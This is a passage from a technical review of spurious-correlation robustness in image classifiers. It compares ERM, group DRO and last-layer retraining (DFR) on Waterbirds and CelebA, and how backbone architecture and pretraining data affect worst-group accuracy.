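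Long training did damage the features in some cases. On CelebA, group balancing scored 89.8% after DFR with early stopping, but 85.4% without it. This may be because group balancing shows the network each portrait of a blond man about 29 times as often as ordinary sampling does, which makes those 1,387 portraits easy to memorise. On Waterbirds, group DRO's features also got somewhat worse as training went on, though by less than its raw score.

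Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM on Waterbirds under eight combinations of settings, then applied DFR to each network. Augmentation here means random crops and flips of the training images.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size | Augmentation | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
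| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | no | 73.4% | 90.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | yes | 24.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | no | 66.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | yes | 71.5% | 91.9% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | no | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | yes | 73.5% | 93.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | no | 69.5% | 89.0% |

With augmentation on, raising the weight decay tenfold lowered ERM's score from 74.9% to 24.1%. In-distribution accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.4%, which is about what a classifier gets by using only the background. The heavier penalty probably kept the network from fitting the 240 training images whose background is misleading, as in the strongly penalised ERM runs by Sagawa and colleagues. But the network's features still contained most of the information about the bird, since DFR reached 88.0%.

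That one run accounts for most of the spread. Without it, the raw scores range over 10 points and the DFR scores over 4, so the features also depend on the settings, but less than the raw scores do. The raw score is also a poor guide to which settings give the best features, since the network with the highest raw score, 76.5%, has the third-lowest DFR score.

Weight decay can also raise the raw score without improving the features. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues got their lowest ERM score with no weight decay, about 5 points below their best ERM score, yet that network had the best DFR score. Some weight decay seemed necessary for good features on only one of their four image datasets, the satellite photographs.

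A robustness method that uses different early stopping or weight decay from the ERM baseline can beat it by a wide margin even if both networks have learned the same features for recognizing birds or hair color.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

DFR is fit on the validation images for both networks, so this doesn't affect the comparison between their features. But it gives ERM with DFR an unfair advantage over group DRO, which uses those images only for tuning. When DFR was fit on training images instead, it scored only 80.7% on CelebA, well below group DRO.

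An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues answers most of this objection. They removed the blond men from the backbone's training data and used them only to fit the last layer, together with equal numbers from the other groups. This needs no more data or labels than group DRO does. Worst-group accuracy was 21.7% with ERM's original last layer and 89.0% with the new one, compared with the 88.9% they cite for group DRO. On Waterbirds the same procedure gave 89.9%, slightly below group DRO's 91.4%. So the last layer mainly needs images of the rare groups that the backbone has not already fitted, rather than extra labelled data.

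DFR also doesn't measure information about the bird that only a further nonlinear layer could use, or how prominent the background is among the features, as long as a linear layer can learn to ignore it. Izmailov and colleagues add that DFR may not find the best linear classifier. The implementation in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) scored 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, compared with Izmailov and colleagues' 91.1% and 89.4%. Training the networks and fitting the last layer differently can therefore change the score by as much as the remaining gap between ERM and group DRO.

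A test that does not involve a new last layer supports the same conclusion. In their experiment with birds against plain grey, Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the correlation between bird and background in the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 94.7% with no correlation, 93.7% with the usual 95% correlation, and 94% with a perfect one. Removing the correlation from the data improved bird recognition by only one point, so a training method that merely compensates for it has little to gain on this backbone.

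That also means Waterbirds leaves little room for a better method to score higher. On ordinary test images, the network trained on data without the spurious correlation reached 91.9%, a point below the 92.9% that ERM with DFR reached in the same paper. Equal scores near the limit of what a ResNet-50 can do with 4,795 images are weak evidence that two methods would learn equally good features on other datasets. Backbones with stronger pretraining do score higher after the same ERM and DFR.

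The most serious limit is that every network in the comparison started from pretrained weights. On Waterbirds, DFR on frozen ImageNet features already gives 88.7%, so fine-tuning by any method could add only a few points. CelebA is more informative because ERM fine-tuning raises the result from 73.1% with frozen ImageNet features to 88.3%. ERM therefore learns a good deal about hair during fine-tuning, and group DRO learned about as much in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues.

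The satellite and X-ray datasets also provide a little evidence, because their images look nothing like ImageNet's and a network has to learn most of its features from the training data. But robustness methods don't have a large lead over ordinary training to keep or lose on either dataset.

When fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, then, ERM ends up with core features about as good as group DRO's. This doesn't show that ERM would learn such features without pretraining, and the experiments that trained from scratch don't answer that question. On Waterbirds, ERM's features from scratch give accuracy little better than chance even with DFR. On CelebA, the experiments from scratch covered ERM and DFR but not group DRO.

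### Why a new last layer is enough

If the fault lies in the last layer, we still need to explain why retraining that layer works, especially since it can work without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues, for example, retrained it on validation images balanced only by class.

| Method | Group labels for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | none | 81.9% | 67.2% |
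| Class-balanced last layer | none | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| DFR, their version | validation set | 92.4% | 87.0% |

They called this a "free lunch". In a further experiment, they split the training data, trained with ERM on one part and retrained the last layer on the other. This could beat class-balanced ERM on all of the data by up to 17%, even though both parts had the same imbalance between groups. They had no explanation for this result.

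The class-balanced last layer scores high on Waterbirds because each class in the validation set is already split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Balancing the classes therefore also balances the groups, making the method effectively the same as DFR. On CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9% of the training images to about 3% of the images used to train the last layer, while group balancing raises it to 25%. The class-balanced last layer scores 73.7% on CelebA, between plain ERM and DFR, as expected if group balance is what matters.

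Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining*, set out to test a different explanation. Late in training, the features of all training images in a class can shrink towards their mean, an effect called neural collapse. The mean depends mostly on the large groups, so a last layer fitted to it could be biased. The features of held-out images would not have collapsed, and gradient descent on those features might find the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, which could be more robust.

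Their measurements went against this. On CelebA the features did not collapse even after more than twice the usual amount of training, and on Waterbirds they had only partly collapsed by the usual stopping point. The retrained last layer was still some way from the widest-margin solution after ten times the standard number of steps. A group's smallest training margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

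They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the held-out images. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. At any given ratio, a retrained last layer scored almost the same as a whole network trained with ERM at that ratio. The match was closest on CelebA, where the two scores had a correlation above 0.99.

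This is a different kind of evidence for Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion. If the score depends almost entirely on the balance of the last layer's training data, then the balance of the backbone's data can't matter much, and skewed training produces features about as usable as those from balanced training. These networks also started from ImageNet weights, so the same limitation applies.

Much of the gain that LaBonte and colleagues found from retraining the last layer on class-balanced data also disappears against a stronger ERM baseline. Hill and colleagues tried three ways of balancing classes: discarding images from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving it more weight in the loss. With the best method for each dataset, class-balanced ERM did nearly as well as class-balanced last-layer retraining. LaBonte and colleagues had sampled the smaller class more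 often, which works poorly for ERM on CelebA, so part of their gain came from a weak baseline. DFR with group labels still beat the best class-balanced ERM on every dataset.

Other methods that don't use group labels for fitting appear to work by finding a better-balanced set of images. One of these, SELF, proposed by LaBonte and colleagues, fine-tunes the last layer on held-out images on which the final ERM network and an earlier checkpoint disagree. These include more images from the worst group than a random sample would. SELF scored 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, where it beat class balancing by ten points. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that balance isn't all that matters, because choosing images by disagreement worked better than choosing those that ERM gets wrong.

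### How balance changes the weight on the spurious feature

Hill and colleagues leave open how a better balance shifts weight from the spurious feature to the core feature. Qiu and colleagues had already proposed an answer for their artificial data, in which the two features agree in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. Suppose the network's output is a sum of evidence from the core feature, with strength $\gamma_c$, and evidence from the spurious feature, with strength $\gamma_s$. The average logistic loss is then proportional to

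$$L=\lambda\log\left(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\right)+(1-\lambda)\log\left(1+e^{\gamma_s-\gamma_c}\right)$$

The best value of $\gamma_s$ follows from setting the derivative to zero.

1. Before the network has learned the core feature, $\gamma_c=0$ and the best $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$. At a correlation of 95% that is 2.9.
2. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls, but only towards half of that value, about 1.5. (Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, which is true of $\gamma_s$ relative to $\gamma_c$.)
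3. On balanced data $\lambda=\frac12$, and the best $\gamma_s$ is zero whatever the value of $\gamma_c$.

So on skewed data, a network that has learned the core feature still does best by giving the spurious one some weight. This is harmless for most images, but when a bird is small or hard to make out, the evidence for it may be weaker than the background's 1.5, and a misleading background determines the prediction. Refitting on balanced data removes the reason for that weight without needing to change the features.

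Retraining the last layer only works if it can reduce reliance on the spurious feature without equally reducing reliance on the core feature. In the small networks that Qiu and colleagues trained, separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and retraining the last layer cut the weights on the spurious group relative to the core group. In image networks, where single neurons are harder to interpret, they fitted one last layer to the core feature and another to the spurious feature, and found that few neurons had large weights in both. They assume this separation in their theory, and they note that features in real datasets may not be so distinct.

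The theory also suggests when a robustness method could improve the features. Once a network has learned a spurious feature with a 95% correlation, the signal for learning the core feature drops to about a fifth of its earlier strength. Neurons that have specialised in the spurious feature also take up capacity, and a small network may never learn the core feature. Group DRO or group balancing would restore some of the lost signal. This could help small networks or networks trained from scratch on limited data, but it could matter much less for a ResNet-50 that has already learned bird features from ImageNet.

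### Methods that aim at better features

Izmailov and colleagues end by asking whether any method can learn much better features than ERM with the same backbone. They name several candidates, such as ensembles and methods that push a network to learn more varied features, but did not test them. Neither LaBonte and colleagues nor Hill and colleagues answer this question, because they work on the last layer.

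A high worst-group score doesn't show that a method has learned better features. Correct-n-Contrast, a 2022 method, tries to find the rare groups without group labels, then trains the network to give images of the same class similar features. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for ERM with DFR. On CelebA it does as well as DFR without fitting on group labels, which is useful in practice. But the gain could come from its features or from its last layer, and finding out which would require fitting a new last layer to both the Correct-n-Contrast and ERM networks on the same images.

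Retraining more than the last layer on balanced data doesn't help either. Kirichenko and colleagues reset and retrained different numbers of layers on the balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% for the last layer alone, 93.1% for the last two layers and 90.7% for the last block of layers. The corresponding figures on CelebA were 88.3%, 87.2% and 83.0%. A few hundred images are apparently too few to learn better features, though they are enough to reweight existing ones.

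With the backbone fixed, ordinary data augmentation has a clearer effect on the features than group DRO does, though it can make them better or worse. At the lower weight decay in the Waterbirds table above, crops and flips raised the DFR score by 2 to 4 points in all three pairs of runs, but at the higher weight decay they lowered it by 2 points. Of the augmentation policies that Izmailov and colleagues tried, AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, gave the best DFR score on each image dataset, though training without augmentation was competitive on all but the X-rays. Random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle, made the features worse on Waterbirds, perhaps because a rectangle can hide a whole bird but rarely a whole background. The largest of these changes was on the satellite photographs, where blending pairs of images cut the DFR score from 42% to 30%.

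## Seventy-eight models compared on Waterbirds and CelebA

Group DRO and ERM produced features of about the same quality on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues also kept the training method fixed at ERM and varied the backbone. They fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite photographs and the chest X-rays, then trained a new last layer for each network with DFR.

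The oldest network is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The strongest are versions of ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers. The set also includes five sizes of ResNet and a range of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Most of the networks were pretrained on labelled photographs from either the standard ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, or the larger ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000. Some of the transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-1k without labels.

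The paper lists only about 40 combinations of architecture and pretraining, so many of the 78 models must be variants. ConvNeXt Large has at least three versions: one pretrained on ImageNet-1k, one on ImageNet-22k, and one on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k.

Every network trained with the same settings, which came from earlier work on the ResNet-50. The learning rate started at 0.003, the weight decay was 0.0001, and training lasted for 100 passes through Waterbirds or 20 through CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that these settings gave poor results for some vision transformers, and expect tuning to help. A low score in the sweep may therefore reflect bad settings rather than bad features, so the high scores are more informative.

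### In-distribution accuracy and worst-group accuracy

On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost linearly with the in-distribution accuracy of the ERM network. The X-rays differ because the dataset has no healthy patients with a chest drain, so a network can rely on the drain without misclassifying any healthy group. DFR often couldn't improve on such a network.

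The definitions don't require such a relation. A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still reach 98.8% in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds, because that group accounts for only 1.2% of the score. On CelebA, a model could misclassify every blond man and still reach 99.1%, higher than any network in the sweep.

In-distribution accuracy was more weakly related to worst-group accuracy when networks kept the last layer trained by ERM. On Waterbirds, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, whatever their in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, although its in-distribution accuracy of 95.45% was lower than the largest ConvNeXt's 96.2%. In-distribution accuracy therefore predicts how much usable information about the core feature a network contains, but not how well its last layer uses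 that information.

This is useful when choosing a backbone, because in-distribution accuracy can be measured without group labels. But the relation holds across a wide range of networks, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and it may not predict which of two strong networks does better when their accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point. The sweep also can't show why some networks do better, since the strongest ones tend to combine newer designs, more parameters and more pretraining data.

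### What a stronger backbone adds

The ResNet-50 figures below are averages of three runs from the comparison with group DRO. The ConvNeXt Large is the version pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k.

| Backbone and method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 68.9% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt Large, ERM | 88.9% | – |
| Best ERM result of any backbone | – | 51% |
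| ResNet-50, DFR | 91.1% | 89.4% |
| ConvNeXt Large, DFR | 97.2% | 92.2% |

On Waterbirds, replacing the ResNet-50 with the ConvNeXt adds 20 points under ERM, almost as much as the 22 points that DFR adds to the ResNet-50. DFR adds only 8 points to the ConvNeXt, so the two gains overlap, as the gains from pretraining and DFR did in the experiments with random weights.

On CelebA, DFR raises the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy by 45 points. Under ERM, switching to the best of the 78 backbones raises it by only 7 points, to 51%, so no backbone in the sweep could replace DFR on this dataset. The 7-point gain is probably an overestimate. The test set has only 180 blond men, so the 51% has a standard error of almost 4 points, and the highest of 78 noisy scores is likely to have benefited from chance.

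After DFR, a stronger backbone also helps less on CelebA than on Waterbirds. The ConvNeXt removes more than two-thirds of the ResNet-50's remaining worst-group errors on Waterbirds, but only about a quarter on CelebA. Its 92.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA is only 1.1 points, or about two images of blond men, above the 91.1% that a ResNet-50 reached with group DRO, early stopping and a new last layer.

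A better backbone can matter outside Waterbirds. On the satellite photographs, a ConvNeXt Small pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 50.6% after DFR, nine points above the ResNet-50. The best result on the dataset's public leaderboard at the time was 47.6%, although DFR has the advantage of fitting its last layer on validation images from the same years as the test images.

### Frozen features

These scores don't show whether a network's features came from the benchmark or from pretraining. To find out, Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to each pretrained network's frozen features before any fine-tuning, then compared the result with the same network's DFR score after ERM fine-tuning.

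The table adds the CelebA figures for a ResNet-50 from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Dataset | Backbone | Pretraining data | DFR, frozen | DFR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 73.1% | 88.3% |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt XLarge | ImageNet-22k | 88.3% | – |

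For most networks, fine-tuning on Waterbirds improved the features only slightly or not at all. The ResNet-50 gained 4.7 points, or 2.9 based on the three-run average of 91.1%, and the ConvNeXt gained 0.3. A frozen ConvNeXt with a new last layer beat a ResNet-50 trained with group DRO, even though the ConvNeXt's features were not learned from the Waterbirds training set.

On the other three image datasets, fine-tuning improved the features of every network. The ResNet-50 gained 15 points on CelebA. A much stronger backbone can make up for a lack of fine-tuning, since the frozen ConvNeXt XLarge matches the fine-tuned ResNet-50 at 88.3%. But the best fine-tuned network in the sweep reached 92.2%, so networks could still learn useful features from CelebA.

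DFR can also measure how well the features encode the spurious feature, if the new last layer is trained to predict the background or the person's gender instead of the class. On CelebA, ERM fine-tuning made gender harder to predict for many of the networks. So ERM doesn't always strengthen the encoding of a spurious feature, even one that helps predict the label, as gender does here. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how well the features encoded the background.

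### Birds in the pretraining data

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the frozen ConvNeXt's score on Waterbirds to its pretraining on ImageNet-22k. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also ImageNet-22k categories, so the network had already learned to tell them apart.

A simple calculation shows why that helps. Suppose the pretrained network has features $z$ and computes a score $u_k^\top z$ for each kind of bird $k$. Adding up the scores for waterbirds and subtracting those for landbirds gives

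$$\sum_{k\in\text{water}}u_k^\top z-\sum_{k\in\text{land}}u_k^\top z=\Big(\sum_{k\in\text{water}}u_k-\sum_{k\in\text{land}}u_k\Big)^{\!\top}z$$

This is again a weighted sum of the features, so a single linear layer can compute it. The new layer only has to learn that gulls belong with pelicans rather than sparrows, not what a gull looks like. The 532 images in DFR's balanced subset are apparently enough for that.

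Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining. The warning also applies to the standard ResNet-50, because it gains only a few points from fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

They did not repeat the pretraining with the bird categories removed from ImageNet-22k, so it is unknown how much the overlap affects the results. The overlap is unlikely to explain the stronger backbones' whole advantage, because the frozen ConvNeXt XLarge also beats the frozen ResNet-50 by 15 points on CelebA, where pretraining on birds does not help, and the ConvNeXt Small does well on satellite photographs.

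The last stage of pretraining also matters. After fine-tuning and DFR, ConvNeXt Large reached 94.3% on Waterbirds when its pretraining ended with ImageNet-22k, and 97.2% when a further stage on ImageNet-1k followed. That 2.9-point difference is about ten times what the ImageNet-22k version gained from fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

### Pretraining with and without labels

In the comparison of ResNet-50s by Izmailov and colleagues, the three networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels did nearly as well as the one pretrained with them, which suggests that the bird labels aren't essential. This is a cleaner test than the sweep, whose backbones differ in several ways at once.

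The three methods that don't use labels each make two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to recognise what the versions have in common.

- SimCLR makes the features of the two versions similar to each other and different from those of other photographs.
- Barlow Twins also makes the two versions agree, but it prevents a trivial solution by pushing the individual features to be uncorrelated.
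- DINO trains the network to predict the output of a second network, which is a slowly updated average of the first.

The choice of objective can matter much more for frozen features. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) tested several families of vision transformers on Waterbirds by fitting a linear classifier to small crops of each image, without group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 72.1% with a "base"-size DINO backbone and 37.2% with a larger "huge" backbone pretrained by masked autoencoding (MAE), where the network reconstructs hidden parts of an image. Both backbones had trained on unlabelled photographs.

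Part of that gap comes from the crops, because each family's own attention maps were used to place them. An attention map shows how strongly the network weighs each patch when summarizing the image. The small DINO model had 69% of its attention inside the box around the bird, while the MAE model used for cropping had 47%. But basing the crops on a better layer raised the MAE score only to 39.6%. MAE's features are also known to work much better after fine-tuning than with a linear classifier alone, so this result does not contradict the ResNet-50 result.

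### Linear classifiers without balanced data

DFR uses group labels to balance the data for its last layer, so its results don't show whether better features would make an ordinary classifier trained on the skewed data rely less on the background. Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) tested this on Waterbirds in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. They froze a range of pretrained networks and trained a linear classifier on each one's features using ERM and the usual training set. They used group labels only on the validation set, to choose the learning rate and weight decay.

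The networks included ResNets, vision transformers and RegNetYs, a family of convolutional networks in many sizes. Some were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, some on SWAG, a much larger collection of photographs with hashtags instead of labels, and some on SWAG and then ImageNet-1k. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Backbone | ImageNet-1k | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
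| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY 128GF | – | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1% | 90.1% |

Unlike the sweep by Izmailov and colleagues, this table separates the effect of pretraining data from that of architecture. For the four networks that appear in all three columns, replacing ImageNet-1k with SWAG raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Adding an ImageNet-1k stage raised it by another 2 to 8 points, in line with the ConvNeXt result.

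Larger or newer architectures alone did little to improve scores. All 16 networks pretrained only on ImageNet-1k scored between 57.8% and 69.7%, and the ResNet-50 scored highest, ahead of networks several times its size. Size started to matter with SWAG pretraining.

Mehta and colleagues present the 90.1% as better than the best robustness method, for which they cite 89.2% with group DRO on a ResNet-50. Other papers report 90.5% to 91.4% for group DRO on the same backbone, so the two are better described as level. The comparison also changes the backbone and the method together. On a frozen ResNet-50, their approach scores 69.7%. (Their abstract describes the ERM baseline of 72% as training from scratch, but their own table shows that it started from ImageNet weights.)

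A better backbone could raise these scores by providing more information about the bird or by making the classifier less likely to rely on the background. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) helps distinguish these explanations by comparing the performance of a plain linear classifier on frozen Waterbirds features with an upper bound on the performance those features allow.

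| Frozen backbone | Plain linear classifier | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.9% | 22.7 points |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 94.1% | 10.6 points |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 94.6% | 6.1 points |

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels on many more images than ImageNet-1k contains. Its plain classifier scores 28.3 points higher than the ResNet-50's. A higher upper bound accounts for 11.7 of those points, and a smaller gap between the bound and the classifier's score accounts for the other 16.6. On these figures, better pretraining helps more by reducing reliance on the background than by raising the bound.

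The background information is still present, though. In the same experiments, removing the neurons that carried the background improved the classifiers on ResNet-50 and RegNetY but not the one on DINOv2. DINOv2 may encode the bird and the background in the same neurons, so removing one damages the other, or its classifier may already have relied too little on the background for the removal to help.

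The scores of linear classifiers also depend on details that have nothing to do with the backbone. The plain ResNet-50 result is 60.2% here and 69.7% in the work of Mehta and colleagues. One such detail is the scale of the features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* analyses a logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the features along their $j$-th principal direction, $v_j$ the classifier's weight per standard deviation along that direction, and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty then equals

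$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

A direction with a hundredth of another's variance incurs a hundred times the penalty for the same influence on the prediction. If the background accounts for more of the variation between images than the bird does, the penalty favours the background. Whitening removes this bias by setting every variance to one.

Whitening the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over unprocessed features, and by 23.6 points over features that were only rescaled one at a time. Whitening needed no group labels. A ten-point difference between two backbones from different papers could therefore come entirely from how the researchers prepared the features and fitted the classifier.

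### Scores of recent backbones

Rammohan and colleagues provide the most useful recent figures, because they tested four sizes of DINOv2 on Waterbirds with the same recipe and frozen backbones. The plain classifier was a logistic regression trained on the training set without group labels, while DFR used the validation set's group labels.

| DINOv2 backbone | Parameters | Plain classifier | Plain classifier, enlarged images | DFR |
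|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 72.7% | 81.6% | 90.4% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 84.0% | 89.9% | 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 89.3% | 90.3% | 97.1% |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 92.8% | – | 96.4% |

On Waterbirds, the benefit of group labels shrinks from 17.7 points on the smallest backbone to 3.6 on the largest. With ViT-G, a plain classifier that uses no group labels matches the 92.9% that DFR gets from a fine-tuned ResNet-50, so a strong enough backbone can replace the robustness method on this dataset.

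The highest scores have not risen since 2022. A frozen ViT-L scores 97.1%, practically the same as the fine-tuned ConvNeXt's 97.2%, and the larger ViT-G scores 0.7 points below ViT-L. Each waterbird group in the test set has 642 images, so that 0.7-point gap would amount to four or five images. The benchmark has little room left to distinguish strong backbones when DFR fits the last layer.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), another recent method paper that uses only the ImageNet ResNet-50, lists DFR at 92.3% on Waterbirds, slightly below the plain classifier's score on ViT-G.

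The size and position of the birds in the dataset also affect the scores. Enlarging the images from 224 to 518 pixels a side added 8.9 points for the smallest DINOv2, although enlargement adds no detail and only spreads the bird over more patches. The bird is usually in the centre of the picture, and cropping each image to its central part, without using any information about the bird, raised the plain classifier's score from 72.7% to 78.7% with ViT-S and from 92.8% to 94.9% with ViT-G. Cropping works less well on off-centre birds. With ViT-S, overall accuracy was 93.1% on the 58 test images with the most central birds and 84.5% on the 58 with the least central.

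Rammohan and colleagues propose a less crude way to crop images. They found that small transformers trained without labels focus attention on the main object better than large ones, while large ones extract better features. They therefore used ViT-S to select two crops and ViT-G to extract features from them, which gave 95.3% without group labels. That is only 0.4 points more than the fixed central crop, so on Waterbirds most of the gain over the full image could come from the birds' position.

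Meta trained DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without labels on about 1.7 billion images. In the same cropping test, its 7-billion-parameter version reached 92.8%, below DINOv2's 95.3%, though the crops were chosen separately for each family. Weak species recognition is unlikely to explain the lower score, because *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.8% for a linear classifier on iNaturalist 2021, a large dataset of plant and animal species, which was better than any earlier model in its comparison.

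Models that learn from images and their captions also score above 90%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. With the paper's method, BAP, three sizes of SigLIP 2, an image-text model from Google, scored 92.4%, 95.3% and 95.6%, and three versions of the older CLIP scored 90.6%, 93.7% and 94.0%. The newer backbone adds less than two points at each size. These figures aren't directly comparable with the DINOv2 ones because the method and the training data are both different.

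High scores on Waterbirds don't mean that newer backbones rely less on context in general. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests how much worse a classifier does when an object appears without its usual surroundings. For linear classifiers on frozen features, the drop grew from 19.3 points with the original DINO to 21.5 with DINOv2 and 23.9 with DINOv3. Training the classifier on images with objects pasted into unusual scenes reduced the DINOv3 drop to 6.0 points. Training the backbone on such images as well eliminated the drop, so some of the dependence on context was in the frozen features.

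CelebA results for recent backbones are scarce. Rammohan and colleagues report one for the smallest DINOv2, again with a plain classifier and no group labels. Its average accuracy was 94.2%, but it correctly classified only 31.1% of blond men and 78.8% of blond women. It did worse on blond men than an ERM-trained ResNet-50, although a larger DINOv2 might do better.

Cropping lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 23.3%, because the model's attention falls on the face or lower body rather than the hair. A small additional network, trained to move the attention to the hair, raised it to 66.1% without group labels. DFR gets 73.1% from a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50, but it uses group labels.

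## Vision transformers against convolutional networks

The best networks in the sweep by Izmailov and colleagues were convolutional, while the DINOv2 backbones that now match them on Waterbirds are transformers. The two groups also differ in pretraining, so their scores don't show whether either architecture relies less on spurious features.

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of the image and uses the same weights at every position. A transformer layer computes the new features of patch $i$ from a weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ over all patches, with no built-in preference for nearby ones. Here $v_j$ comes from patch $j$, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend on what the patches contain. Ghosal, Ming and Li noted in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) that this flexibility might make transformers more prone to overfitting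 and to picking up spurious correlations.

To find out, they fine-tuned both kinds of network on Waterbirds with ERM. The convolutional networks were BiT (Big Transfer) models, which are based on the ResNet and were pretrained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k (which Izmailov and colleagues call ImageNet-22k). The transformers were ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and DeiT, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the largest network of each kind.

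| | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-1k | Gain from the larger set, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-B/16 or DeiT-B/16) | 89.3% | 44.6% | 44.7 |
| Convolutional network (BiT R50x3) | 80.5% | 60.3% | 20.2 |
| Transformer's lead, in points | 8.8 | −15.7 | |

The transformer is ahead with the larger pretraining set and far behind with the smaller one. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks after large-scale pretraining and less robust without it. The convolutional network leads by 3.5 points on average across the two pretraining sets, while using the larger set adds 32 points on average across the two networks. In these results, pretraining matters much more than the choice of network family.

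### Size, recipe and fine-tuning

BiT R50x3 also has more parameters (211 million) than the transformers in the table (86 million), but the same reversal appears between networks of nearly equal size. With the larger pretraining set, ViT-S/16 (22 million parameters) scored 85.5% and BiT R50x1 (24 million) scored 75.1%. With the smaller pretraining set, DeiT-S/16 scored 46.7% and BiT R50x1 scored 63.5%.

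The difference in pretraining recipes is a more serious problem. DeiT's recipe uses different data augmentation from ViT's, so the transformer's 44.7-point gain reflects both more data and a different recipe. BiT's 20.2-point gain is a better estimate of the larger set's effect.

The fine-tuning settings differed too. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for 2,000 steps and every BiT network for 500, with 512 images per step, or about 214 passes through Waterbirds for the transformer and 53 for BiT. The transformer's initial learning rate was ten times as high. They also enlarged the transformers' input images to 384 pixels a side, but did not state the image size in their description of the BiT runs. Image size can affect Waterbirds results considerably, as the DINOv2 results showed.

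Some of the 8.8-point lead could come from these choices. In a separate experiment with ViT-S/16, accuracy on the rare groups kept rising until about the fiftieth pass, well after average accuracy had levelled off at the thirtieth. BiT's runs used a much lower learning rate and ended at about that point. All the BiT networks had fitted their training images perfectly by then, so it's unclear whether more training would have helped.

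Ghosal and colleagues attribute ViT's advantage to learning more from rare examples. They removed up to 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, leaving as few as about five. BiT R50x1's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while ViT-S/16's declined less. The result is useful for small groups, but the two networks again had different fine-tuning settings.

### The same bird on two backgrounds

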